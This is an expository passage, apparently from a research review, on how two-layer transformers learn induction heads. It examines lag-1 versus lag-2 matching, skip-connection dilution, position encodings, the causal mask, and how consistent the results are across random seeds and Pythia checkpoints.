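| Lag | Learning signal, mean of $r^{l+1}$ | Mutual information, mean of $r^{2l}$ |
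|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 5 | 1/7 | 1/11 |

Suppose half of the sequences have $r=0.8$ and the other half $r=-0.8$. In the first kind, tokens tend to repeat at any short distance, so a head at any short lag helps a little. In the second kind, if the last token is B, the next is probably A. Candidates with a B one or three places before them are also mostly A, so a head at lag 1 or 3 leads to the right prediction, but candidates with a B two places before them are mostly B, so a head at lag 2 leads to the wrong one. The signals at lag 2 are therefore $0.8^3\approx 0.51$ in the first kind and $-0.51$ in the second, and they cancel. At lag 3, the signal is $0.8^4\approx 0.41$ in both.

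The calculation assumes that the second layer already matches equal tokens. A symmetric chain alone provides no leading signal for this matching, because its two tokens are equally common.

Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in full transformers, at short lags in the first layer's position terms, shortly before the second drop in the loss. An early attention map with some weight on lag 3 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is starting to use a longer history. The learning signal for a lag can also be quite different from how informative the lag is. In this chain, lag 2 is the second most informative lag but gets no signal on average.

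### Which layer leads

In the minimal model, the second layer has to start learning before the first. If ordinary transformers train in the same order, which of the two matches they learn first depends on what the second layer can compare while the first layer still weights all its inputs equally.

The idea that later parts of the network learn first comes from *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023). Its sequences use 65 different characters and imitate the letter statistics of Shakespeare's text, except after a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, each trigger is always followed by the same output character, which is chosen anew for every sequence. With fixed triggers, a two-layer transformer predicted these outputs with over 99% accuracy after their first occurrence, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

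To track training, Bietti and colleagues froze many weights at random values and measured how well each remaining matrix had stored the pairs of vectors it needs. The model first learned the letter statistics that all sequences share. The induction head then formed from the top layer down, starting with the second layer's output matrix, which learned to turn attended tokens into predictions while attention was still spread evenly across the tokens. It could do this because the correct output character has usually appeared in the sequence already, so an average of all the tokens includes it. In their theory, the second layer's keys then learn to match, and after that the first layer's keys learn to attend to the previous token.

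*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* proves that the parts of the circuit form in a fixed order in a still simpler setting. The model sees a list of labeled items, then one of the items again, and has to give its label. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that when training starts from zero, three numbers account for the whole circuit, one each for the first layer's copying, the second layer's match and the output. Training only these three gave almost the same curves, slightly faster. At zero, only the output number has a nonzero gradient, because the match affects the prediction only through the output, and the copying only through both the match and the output.

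Other proofs fix the order in which the layers are trained rather than deriving it. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses the same order as Bietti and colleagues, and assumes that the second layer has already been trained when it analyzes the first layer's keys. Nichani and colleagues train the first layer first, but only after giving the second layer a small identity part. The first layer would get no signal without that part, so their choice is consistent with the second layer learning first.

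Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, tested whether the order of training matters. Their model has one attention layer and an output layer, and must recognise whether a word of any length contains a particular symbol. When both layers trained together, the output weights distinguished the symbol before the attention did. They also proved that, for any initial output weights, one attention step followed by full training of the output layer fails for at least one choice of symbol. Training succeeds with one output step, then one attention step, then further output training. This supports the principle that attention needs the component that reads its output to be partly trained first, but a model with one attention layer can't show which of two attention layers learns first.

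The order in which the layers learn is less clear in full two-layer transformers. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a study of models that find and copy repeated vectors, the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads during the same drop in the loss, around step 200. If one layer learned first, the gap was too short to stand out in these scores. Edelman and colleagues also say that the order is less clear in their transformers than in the minimal model.

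Attention maps are a poor way to tell whether the second layer learns to match tokens before the first layer learns to copy them. A second layer that already tests for equality will still attend almost evenly if the first layer gives it only blends of tokens, so it looks untrained until the first layer starts copying individual tokens. Answering the question requires comparing the weights themselves, as Bietti and colleagues did. In Singh and colleagues' clamping experiment, a ready-made previous-token head did little to speed up learning while the model still had to learn to use its output, which offers some indirect support for the second layer learning first.

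### One diluted copy or two

None of these analyses can show which of two matches a transformer learns first. In the minimal model of Edelman and colleagues, the query is always the raw last token, $x_T$. The first layer can learn to attend two tokens back, but the second layer then compares $x_T$ with $x_{j-2}$. The older-token match needs $x_{T-1}$ in the query, so the model can represent only the nearest-token match of the two. The reduced model of Nichani and colleagues has the same limit.

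A rough scaling argument extends the analysis to the trigram task. It doesn't come from any of these papers, and it is a heuristic, not a proof. Suppose the first layer still attends evenly, as it did at the start of Varre and colleagues' runs. The blend at candidate $j$ then contains $x_{j-1}$ and $x_{j-2}$ with a weight of about $1/j$ each. The blend at the last position contains $x_{T-1}$ with a weight of $1/T$, while the skip connection supplies $x_T$ with a weight of 1. A comparison in the second layer multiplies the weights on its two sides:

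| Match | Weight in the query | Weight in the key | Product | At $j=16$, $T=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_T$ with $x_{j-1}$ | 1 | $1/j$ | $1/j$ | 0.063 |
| $x_{T-1}$ with $x_{j-2}$ | $1/T$ | $1/j$ | $1/(jT)$ | 0.002 |

The older-token match is weaker by a further factor of $T$, which is 32 in the main experiment. The same factor affects the first layer's signal, because moving a candidate's attention towards lag 1 improves a comparison with a token that the query contains in full, while moving it towards lag 2 improves a comparison with a token that makes up only 1/32 of the blend at the last position.

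This is a possible mechanism for the skip-connection conjecture. Matching an older token requires an extra copy, and while that copy is missing, dilution would make the learning signal for the match very weak. Once one head has learned to attend at lag 1, the additional dilution factor disappears.

The factor of 32 doesn't necessarily mean that learning takes 32 times as long. The argument considers one pair of tokens at a time and ignores the others in each blend, which add noise and signals of their own. In the minimal model, for example, the first push on $W$ came from overall frequencies rather than any single token. Varre and colleagues' second layer has a softmax, which cancels anything that raises all candidates' scores equally, so much of that frequency signal should disappear there. Adam may also make up for part of the difference, and random starting weights can slightly bias one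 head towards some lag before training begins.

By the long bigram plateau in the main run, both heads had settled on lag 1, so the softmax slowed any shift to lag 2 far more than evenly spread attention would have. Dilution therefore doesn't explain the plateau either.

Dilution can slow learning considerably. For the item-and-label task, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues prove that the time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. Their task has only one match, so the result doesn't show how dilution would affect a second match.

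Varying the sequence length would test the argument on trigrams. If dilution causes the order, the initial advantage of the nearest-token match should be a quarter as large at $T=8$ as at $T=32$, and exceptions to the order should be more common in short sequences. The test needs a model that trains only on its last prediction, as Varre and colleagues' does, because a model that trains on every position also learns from queries near the beginning of the sequence, where $x_{T-1}$ is hardly diluted. The test also needs a small vocabulary, because eight tokens would otherwise contain few repeated pairs.

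## Whether the data or the position encoding favour the nearest token

The dilution argument assumes that the two matches are equally useful once the copies exist, and that a head can find lag 2 as easily as lag 1. If the nearest token were more useful for predicting the next one, or if the position encoding made lag 1 easier to find, either difference might explain the learning order without the skip connection.

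### When the nearest token carries more information

The nearest token in a first-order Markov chain always carries at least as much information about the next token as any older one, by the data processing inequality. For example, a chain might have two possible tokens, A and B, with each token repeating the previous one with probability 0.9. If the last token is B, the next is B with probability 0.9. If we know only that the token before the last is B, the probability is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, and if we know only that the token before that is B, it is about 0.76.

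*Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) turns the inequality into a training objective for finding each token's parent. In a bigram task, the parent is the previous token (lag 1), and the data alone explain why heads end up attending to it.

The trigram task is different because the older token also affects the next token directly. Varre and colleagues note that neither token matters more when the program draws the tables uniformly. This is because swapping the two tokens in every history, so that the row for A B becomes the row for B A, gives another table that the program was equally likely to draw. The same holds for $\alpha=0.5$, the value in their main experiment, since the rows are still independent draws from one distribution.

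This symmetry applies to the tables but not quite to the sequences. The nearest and the older token are next to each other, so each carries some information about the other. Swapping their roles in the table changes the amount of that information.

### A two-token example

A small family of sequences shows the size of this effect. Let each token be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the average of the next token be

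$$
\mathbb E[x_t\mid x_{t-2},x_{t-1}]=a\,x_{t-2}+b\,x_{t-1},\qquad |a|+|b|\le 1 .
$$

Here $a$ is the direct influence of the older token and $b$ that of the nearest. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the correlations between tokens one and two places apart. Multiplying the equation by $x_{t-1}$ and averaging gives $r_1=a\,r_1+b$, and multiplying it by $x_{t-2}$ gives $r_2=a+b\,r_1$. Therefore

$$
r_1=\frac{b}{1-a},\qquad r_2=a+b\,r_1 .
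$$

The squared correlation measures how useful a match is. If a candidate far from the end of the sequence matches at lag $l$, the candidate's token and the token to be predicted both have correlation $r_l$ with the same earlier symbol, so they agree with probability $(1+r_l^2)/2$. For these sequences, $r_l^2$ also equals the chi-squared mutual information between tokens $l$ places apart.

The table compares one pair of influences with its mirror image:

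| Older influence $a$ | Nearest influence $b$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Correct token after a nearest-token match | Correct token after an older-token match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5125 | 70% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 58% | 67% |

If both cases are equally common, the mean squared correlation is about 0.275 at lag 1 and 0.300 at lag 2. The older token is slightly more informative on average, so these data don't favour learning the nearest-token match first.

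The difference comes from the indirect influence. In the first case, neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.625, so the older token gains $0.5\times0.625\approx0.31$ through the nearest one. In the second case, neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.4, so the nearest token gains $0.5\times0.4=0.2$ through the older one. The token with the weaker direct influence gains more when it is the older of the two.

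The result also holds when every allowed pair $(a,b)$ is equally likely, with mean squares of 0.227 at lag 1 and 0.273 at lag 2.

A lone lag-2 head doesn't help in this family either. A candidate where $x_{j-2}$ equals $x_T$ has the correct token with probability $(1+r_1r_2)/2$. Changing the sign of $b$ flips the sign of $r_1$ and leaves $r_2$ unchanged, so if both signs of $b$ are equally common, this probability averages exactly one half. That is no better than chance, even though the older token is informative.

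This calculation is an illustration and doesn't prove anything about the Dirichlet tables that Varre and colleagues used. In the family above, two numbers determine all four rows, so the rows are related, whereas Dirichlet rows are drawn independently. With independent rows, only the candidates that match on both tokens were drawn from the relevant row. In the five-token task, roughly one in five candidates that match on either token also matches on the other, so both one-token rules have about the same share of full matches. Any remaining difference must come from how often the pairs occur. An experimenter could measure this difference without training a model by drawing many tables and computing the best possible loss from each token alone.

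### Data that favour one lag

In their one-layer task, Yüksel and colleagues could control which lags were more informative. By default they made the nearest group of tokens the strongest, because nearby tokens in natural language tend to be more strongly correlated. When they made the farthest group the strongest and gave the groups unequal lengths, the model again learned the groups in order of strength, starting with the farthest.

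The stages were even easier to see in this reversed version. Yüksel and colleagues take this as a sign that the sequential structure of the task also affects training. Their theory leaves out that structure, so shuffling the positions would change only their labels.

When two positions in a group had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the heads also attended more to the stronger one. Another experiment used overlapping groups, with the strongest at lags 5 to 8, the next at lags 3 to 6 and the weakest at lags 1 to 4. The overlap made it unclear which positions mattered most, and models with three and four heads learned them in different orders.

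Yüksel and colleagues varied the ratio between the strengths of successive groups in a smaller version of the model. At a ratio of 1.5, there were three clear stages. At 1.3, there were still three, but they overlapped. With equal strengths, there were only two, because the model learned the last two groups together.

In the two-token family, the corresponding ratio is the square root of $0.300/0.275$, or about 1.04, in favour of the older token. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but an imbalance this small, and in the wrong direction, is unlikely to explain why all five seeds learned lag 1 first.

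D'Angelo and colleagues changed the data of the n-gram task by comparing tables with independent rows to tables drawn from a hierarchical prior, which makes some rows similar. They first draw an overall distribution of tokens, then a parent distribution near it for each token. For each pair of tokens, they draw a row near the parent of the pair's most recent token. The rows for A B and C B therefore have the same parent, and the row for A C has a different one.

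Both steps used a Dirichlet distribution with a total concentration of 5, which is enough to calculate how similar the rows are. The squared difference between the next-token probabilities of two histories is on average 2.2 times as large when the histories share only the older token as when they share only the nearest. Before any of the sequence has been seen, sharing only the older token is no better than sharing neither. The older token still helps pick out the full matches among the candidates that match on the nearest.

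D'Angelo and colleagues say the trained second layer gives more weight to the nearest-token match because of the shared parents, but they note that they haven't proved such weights optimal. The best weights are still unknown for both kinds of data.

The formula derived for independent rows gives both matches the same weight. With five tokens, $\alpha=1$ and a sequence of 64 tokens, it multiplies a candidate's weight by about 7.7 for each match, whichever token matches. A hand-built circuit with these equal weights came close to the best possible predictor, so a good solution for independent rows doesn't have to favour the nearest token.

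Final weights don't show which match developed first, but the hierarchical prior suggests an experiment in which the program instead draws each row near a parent that belongs to the older token. Only the older-token match would then be useful on its own. If models still learned the nearest-token match first, the data could hardly be the cause. If the order reversed, weakening the link between the rows step by step would show how large an advantage in the data is needed to outweigh the missing copy.

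### Position encodings without a preference for nearness

A position encoding could favour lag 1 even when the data don't. The main model of Varre and colleagues is a good test because its table of first-layer scores doesn't encode which positions are close. For a sequence of 32 tokens, the causal mask leaves each head 528 scores, each with its own weight. Of these, 31 are for lag 1 and 30 are for lag 2. The model still settled on lag 1 first in all five seeds.

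Lag 1 has one more score than lag 2 because position 2 has a predecessor but no token two places back. The difference is too small to matter, since each head has to raise about thirty separate scores to attend consistently at either lag.

The position vectors in their ordinary transformer don't favour nearness either. One-hot vectors make any two positions equally different, and learned vectors usually start out random, so they have no systematic relation to distance. In Edelman and colleagues' relative encoding, all positions help train the same vector for a given lag. This should make any fixed lag easier to learn, but lag 2 benefits as much as lag 1. With all of these encodings, the models learned to match the nearest token first.

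In the blog post *Sparse attention 2*, Liu (2026) trained a single attention layer, without position vectors, to copy the second-to-last token. The model learned to avoid the last token by giving a low score to tokens that resemble it. But it couldn't tell the earlier tokens apart, so with four tokens it could only pick one of the first three at random.

In the other post, *Sparse attention 4*, Liu added learned position vectors, and the model found the right token. The vector for the previous position, the third of four, had moved in the opposite direction from all the others, and the attention matrix gave high scores to opposite vectors. Liu notes that the same analysis applies to a token three places back or at any other distance.

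Yüksel and colleagues' full model also used absolute position encodings. If these favoured near positions at all, the difference in strength outweighed that effect in the reversed experiment.

### Encodings that do favour near positions

Many language models use position encodings that favour some distances over others. In *Behind RoPE* (2025), Kim, Liu and colleagues write that position encodings generally give higher scores to queries and keys that are close together. The simplest way to do this is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for every step back. If that amount is 0.5, a head that has learned nothing else gives lag 1 about 1.65 times the weight of lag 2.

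Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which is common in recent language models, is less straightforward. It splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its position. The score then depends on the distance $d$ through a sum of waves,

$$
\text{score}(d)=\sum_r \kappa_r\cos(\omega_r d-\psi_r),
$$

where $\omega_r$ is the speed of rotation, and the strength $\kappa_r$ and the shift $\psi_r$ depend on the query and the key. Take a single wave with $\omega=1$ and $\kappa=1$. With no shift, the scores at lags 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.54 and −0.42, so nearer positions score higher. With a shift of 2, the order is reversed. *LLM Biases* (2026) accordingly concludes that RoPE can favour some positions over others, but not necessarily the most recent ones.

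An encoding that favours near positions would help a head find lag 1, but it could also reduce the older-token match's disadvantage. The scaling argument from the previous section gives a rough estimate of this reduction. With a penalty of 0.5 per step and a long sequence, an untrained head gives about 39% of its attention to the current position, 24% to lag 1 and 14% to lag 2. The nearest-token match compares $x_T$, at full weight, with a copy of weight 0.24. The older-token match compares copies of weight 0.24 and 0.14, whose product is about 0.035. The nearest-token match is therefore about seven times stronger, compared with 32 times when attention is spread evenly over 32 tokens.

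The older-token match benefits because the last position now holds a much less diluted copy of $x_{T-1}$. The estimate suggests that a preference for near positions could make the two matches develop closer together in time, though both explanations predict the same order.

### What the causal mask adds

The causal mask can also carry information about position. When attention is spread evenly, each position receives an average of all tokens so far, so neighbouring positions average almost the same tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) measures how often the nearer of two earlier positions has the vector more similar to the current position's. In untrained six-layer models, the rate was about 50% (chance) before the first attention layer and 97% to 99% after it. Training lowered the rate to between 80%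 and 95%.

These rates show how reliable the pattern is, but not how large. Kim and colleagues derived its size for a simple case in which the attention layers have no learned weights. Before the first layer, all other positions have the same expected score, whatever their distance. After it, nearer positions score higher. For unrelated tokens, their formula gives the following similarities to position 12:

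| Earlier position | Similarity to position 12 |
|---|---|
| 11 (lag 1) | 0.096 |
| 10 (lag 2) | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.060 |

Lag 1 is ahead of lag 2 by less than 2%, and the preference arises too late to help a first-layer head choose between them. It would make the second layer favour candidates near the end of the sequence, which is the other kind of recency.

Even this small effect should be absent from Varre and colleagues' main model. Kim and colleagues' derivation shows that position 12 has the same plain dot product with every earlier position, about 0.146 in this example. Later positions score higher only after normalization, which divides each vector by its length. Early positions average fewer tokens, so their vectors are longer and the division reduces their scores more. Varre and colleagues' simplified model doesn't normalize its vectors, and its first-layer scores don't depend on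 them.

The mask could matter more in deeper networks. Kim and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights and no position encoding. Its learned weights made the second layer's preference for near positions much stronger than in the calculation. A previous-token head in a later layer could use this preference, but the first-layer heads of a two-layer model can't.

Over several layers, the mask also favours the earliest tokens over the nearest ones. The first token is part of every later position's average, so its influence builds up from layer to layer. With two layers that attend evenly over 32 tokens and have no skip connections, the first token contributes 12.7% of the output at the last position, and the second-last token contributes 0.2%.

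*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes this effect and tests it with examples in which the correct answer depended on the first item as often as on the last. Models with a causal mask but no position encoding developed a bias only toward the beginning. Relative encodings work against this bias by making attention decrease with distance within each layer.

According to the calculation in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), the last token, $x_T$, has a separate spike of influence in an untrained transformer with skip connections, because it reaches the output without being averaged with the others. The spike doesn't extend to the second-last token, which still has to pass through attention. So $x_T$ has a built-in advantage at the start of training, and it is the token that the nearest-token match needs in its query.

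## How far the order holds across initialisations and in language models

The early advantage of $x_T$ comes from the architecture, not from the random starting weights. If this advantage causes the learning order, the order should be the same for almost every seed. Two runs can also reach a stage after about the same number of steps, or use the same head for the same job, but none of these kinds of agreement implies another. Edelman and colleagues' ten bigram runs all went through the same stages, but their plateaus differed in length.

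We have little reason to expect the same head to do the same job in every run, because swapping two heads in a layer, together with the weights applied to their outputs, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Which of two heads at lag 1 moves to lag 2 therefore depends only on the random initialisation. Lags 1 and 2 aren't interchangeable in this way, so the model could still learn to match them in the same order in every run.

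### Identical and nearly identical heads

The starting weights also affect how long the heads stay together. Yüksel and colleagues tested this on their copying task, in which three groups of earlier tokens influence the next one. They used a reduced version of their one-layer model, without a skip connection or normalization. The value matrices started at zero, and the attention weights started at random values between $-u$ and $u$. The smaller $u$ was, the more slowly the model learned. At $u=0$ it stopped after learning the first group.

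Heads that start exactly alike get the same gradient at every step, so they act as a single head. For heads that start nearly alike, Yüksel and colleagues' proof for the regression version of the task limits how fast they can separate. If each head starts within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a common path, then

$$
\text{distance at time } t\;\le\;\epsilon\,e^{ct}\qquad\text{for}\quad t\le\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{2c},
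$$

where $c$ depends on the task and the number of heads but not on $\epsilon$. An initial difference of 0.01 keeps the heads close until at least $t=2.3/c$, and a difference of 0.0001 until $4.6/c$. Making the heads a hundred times more alike thus only doubles the guaranteed time.

The model with $u=0$ still learned a first group, so it needed random differences only for the heads to separate. The same should apply to the n-gram task. Two first-layer heads that start identical, with equal second-layer weights for their copies, can't divide the two lags between them. Random differences let one head move away from lag 1, but they don't necessarily determine which lag is learned first.

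Training also led to the same kind of final solution, although the copying task allows others. Suppose the scores for the next token are $A_1x_{t-1}+A_2x_{t-2}$. One head can copy each token, but two blended heads can produce exactly the same scores:

$$
(2A_1-A_2)\big(\tfrac23x_{t-1}+\tfrac13x_{t-2}\big)+(2A_2-A_1)\big(\tfrac13x_{t-1}+\tfrac23x_{t-2}\big).
$$

In Yüksel and colleagues' main experiments, the heads consistently ended up with separate groups instead of blends.

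### When no group is stronger

Random starting weights can determine the order if the task doesn't. In their experiment with three equally strong groups, Yüksel and colleagues attribute which group comes first to random symmetry breaking, in which small accidental differences grow until one group dominates. Their plot for this experiment shows the loss, so readers can't tell from it which group came first or whether that changed with the seed.

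In the regression version, groups of equal strength are interchangeable, so the winner should change with the seed. Each group would then win about a third of the runs, and the nearest group would win five out of five with a probability of $(1/3)^5$, or about 0.4%. The actual sequences are less symmetric because tokens at different positions are correlated, so one group could have a small advantage.

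The copying task requires no matching, so a lag-2 head is as useful on its own as a lag-1 head, but in the n-gram task it is useless alone. If the lag learned first varies across initialisations in the copying task but is consistently lag 1 in the n-gram task, that would point to the matching circuit as the cause, rather than a general tendency of attention heads to find near positions first.

However, the equal-strength experiment also lacked a skip connection. In Yüksel and colleagues' full model, the skip connection supplies the nearest token of the nearest group without attention, which might favour that group even though the task involves no matching. Repeating the equal-strength experiment with and without the skip connection, over a few dozen seeds each, would show how much preference the skip connection creates by itself.

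A wider spread of starting weights might also produce exceptions in the n-gram task, by giving a head a random initial lean towards lag 2. The size of this lean depends on the position encoding. In the main model of Varre and colleagues, a head has about thirty scores for each lag, and random differences among them mostly average out. If each starting score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between the average scores for lag 1 and lag 2 has a standard deviation of only $0.26s$. In a model with a single score per lag it is $1.41s$, more than five times as large. Exceptions should therefore be easiest to find in models with one score per lag and widely spread starting weights. The order might hold even in those models, because a head that starts near lag 2 still can't help on its own.

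### Heads that start at different lags

*Unveiling Induction Heads* uses starting weights that settle the division of labour in advance. The model has one head for each lag in a window of $M$ lags, and head $h$ starts with a higher score for lag $h$ than for any other. The paper describes this as slightly breaking the symmetry between the heads, but the required lead is large:

$$
\Delta w\;\ge\;\ln(M-1)-\ln\!\Big[\big(1+\tfrac{\rho}{14}\big)^{1/(2M)}-1\Big].
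$$

Here $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the most informative set of lags is ahead of the runner-up. With a lead of this size, head $h$ puts at least a fraction $(1+\rho/14)^{-1/(2M)}$ of its attention on lag $h$ after the softmax. With three heads, that fraction is more than 98.8% for any $\rho$, so the heads are already almost copying heads before training starts.

The first stage of training then changes only the feed-forward layer, which has one adjustable strength for each possible set of lags. The strength of the best set grows exponentially relative to all the others. If that set contains lags 1 and 2, the model selects both matches together, so nothing causes a pause at the bigram rule. Varre and colleagues note that this setup removes the stages they study. The learning order therefore depends on the model still having to form its copies as well as on the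 task.

The model in *Unveiling Induction Heads* also differs in that it adds an empty position after the last token and makes its prediction there, which matters for the skip-connection conjecture. Head 1 copies $x_T$ to this position and head 2 copies $x_{T-1}$, just as they copy $x_{j-1}$ and $x_{j-2}$ to a candidate. Each match therefore needs exactly one head, and the skip connection supplies neither token in the query.

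This makes the architecture a natural test of the conjecture. An experimenter could start all heads with nearly even attention and train all the weights together on independent tables. If the skip connection causes the order, lag 1 should lose most of its advantage. If the model still learned the nearest-token match first in almost every seed, something other than the skip connection would have to explain the order.

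### Previous-token heads in Pythia models

Studies of language models cover many more seeds than the n-gram experiments, but their evidence is less direct because researchers have mostly tracked heads rather than matches. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied 36 training runs of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The runs cover nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

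Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through each model at 16 checkpoints. For every head and sentence, he averaged the share of attention that went from each token after the first to the token just before it. He then tracked the highest average among each model's heads.

The timing was very similar across runs. Strong attention to the previous token emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between two runs was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

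These correlations partly reflect the shape of the curves, since any two curves that stay low and then rise between the same checkpoints will correlate strongly. Heads that formed several hundred steps apart could also appear to form at the same time, because there are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, and later ones are at least 1,000 steps apart.

Trott describes the timing of previous-token heads as systematic, but not their location. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest of these heads formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across all models, heads in later layers attended less to the previous token on average, with a regression coefficient of −0.11 for layer depth. The strongest individual heads tended to be in the middle layers, though not consistently.

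Trott measured where the heads attended, but not how they affected the predictions. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, examined what such heads do in phrases like "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", where the word before the noun shows whether "lamb" means the meat or the animal. In the main version of Pythia-14M, one head in layer 3 gave this word 76% of the noun's attention on average.

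Rivière and Trott tested whether the head responded to position or content by inserting words between the adjective and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head then attended mainly to "of", the word just before the noun, as a previous-token head would. A second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". A head that attends to the previous word in ordinary phrases therefore does not necessarily attend at a fixed lag.

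Switching off either head made the model worse at separating the two meanings, but the head that followed the content mattered more early in training and the previous-token head mattered more later. The most important head for a task can therefore change within a single run, which is another reason not to expect it to be the same in every seed.

Rivière and Trott also repeated the attention measurements for nine seeds of Pythia-14M at all 154 checkpoints. In each seed, the largest increase again came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The most attentive head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Trott used the same nine seeds, so the agreement is a check on the method and doesn't add new models to the sample.

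### Smaller and larger language models

A two-layer language model leaves less room for variation between layers, because an induction head can use only copies from an earlier layer. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four seeds of such a model. It has no feed-forward layers, eight heads per layer and three million weights, and it learned from ordinary text. Its architecture is therefore close to that of the n-gram models. These are the heads that earlier work had identified in each seed, numbered from 0 to 7 within each layer:

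| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 5 | 6, 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0, 3 | 6 | 1, 3 |

Every seed has at least one previous-token head in the first layer, but the number and positions of these heads vary between seeds. Two of the six pairs of seeds have a previous-token head in the same position. Random placement would give about 1.6 such pairs on average, so the overlap is consistent with chance.

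In seed 1, the previous-token heads began to form before step 9,000 and the induction heads somewhat later. Wang and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages differ only slightly in the other seeds. They also measured how each head affects the loss on different kinds of tokens, and found a very similar overall organisation in all four models. The details of development varied more. For example, a group of tokens made up of repeated spaces separated from the rest during training in only two of the four seeds.

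Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found the same variation in a larger model with 51 million weights. Xu trained it with six seeds on simple stories that sometimes contained a secret code word, which the model had to recall later. All six runs learned the task, but each used different heads. In one run, switching off the four heads responsible reduced accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while switching off four other heads in the same layer made no difference, so the task clearly depended on those particular heads.

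Xu also measured when previous-token and induction heads formed in three models with about a billion active weights, one of them from the Pythia family. The heads all formed between 0.3% and 2.1% of the way through training. In a run of 143,000 steps, that would be between about step 430 and step 3,000, which fits Trott's result for smaller models.

### Why these results don't settle the order

Previous-token heads appear early and regularly, which is consistent with models learning the nearest-token match first. A simpler explanation is that nearby tokens in ordinary text are usually more informative than distant ones, so a model benefits from attending to the previous token even if it doesn't compare tokens.

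A language model can also use the copied tokens without searching for earlier matches, because its weights can store common word sequences. The skip connection supplies the last token, which is enough to predict the second word of a common pair. Wang and colleagues' model learned such pairs during the first 900 steps, before its previous-token heads began to form. A head at lag 1 adds the token before the last one, and a head at lag 2 adds the token before that. Heads could therefore form in order of lag because each adds the most useful token still missing. The in-context n-gram task rules out this explanation because it uses a new table for every sequence.

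None of these studies compares when lag-1 and lag-2 heads form either. Xu's classification has a separate category for previous-token heads but averages lags 2 to 5 into a single "local" category, so it can't show when a lag-2 head forms.

Heads that look mainly two tokens back exist in trained language models. The blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes one in the first layer of a two-layer, attention-only model, alongside a previous-token head. When the model received only position vectors, the previous-token head put almost all its attention on lag 1. The look-back-two head was much less precise, putting about 59% of its attention on lag 2, 28% on lag 1 and 10% on lag 3. With random tokens added, its attention spread further and resembled a weighted average of the last five tokens.

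A head this blurred may have developed later or less completely than its neighbour. Alternatively, a rough summary of the last few tokens may be more useful for predicting text than an exact copy of the token at lag 2. The measurements come from the finished model, so they don't distinguish between these explanations.

Trott's measurement would be easy to extend to lag 2 by averaging the attention to the token two places back. The Pythia checkpoints are public, and Trott ran the analysis on a laptop. If strong lag-2 heads appeared several thousand steps after the previous-token heads in most of the 36 runs, the order of the heads would be clear. If both appeared between steps 512 and 2,000, the existing checkpoints would be too far apart to show which came first, and someone would have to train new models and save them more often. In either case, the order of the heads would not show whether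 the models had learned the two matches in that order. Showing that would require measuring how the later layers compare the copies.
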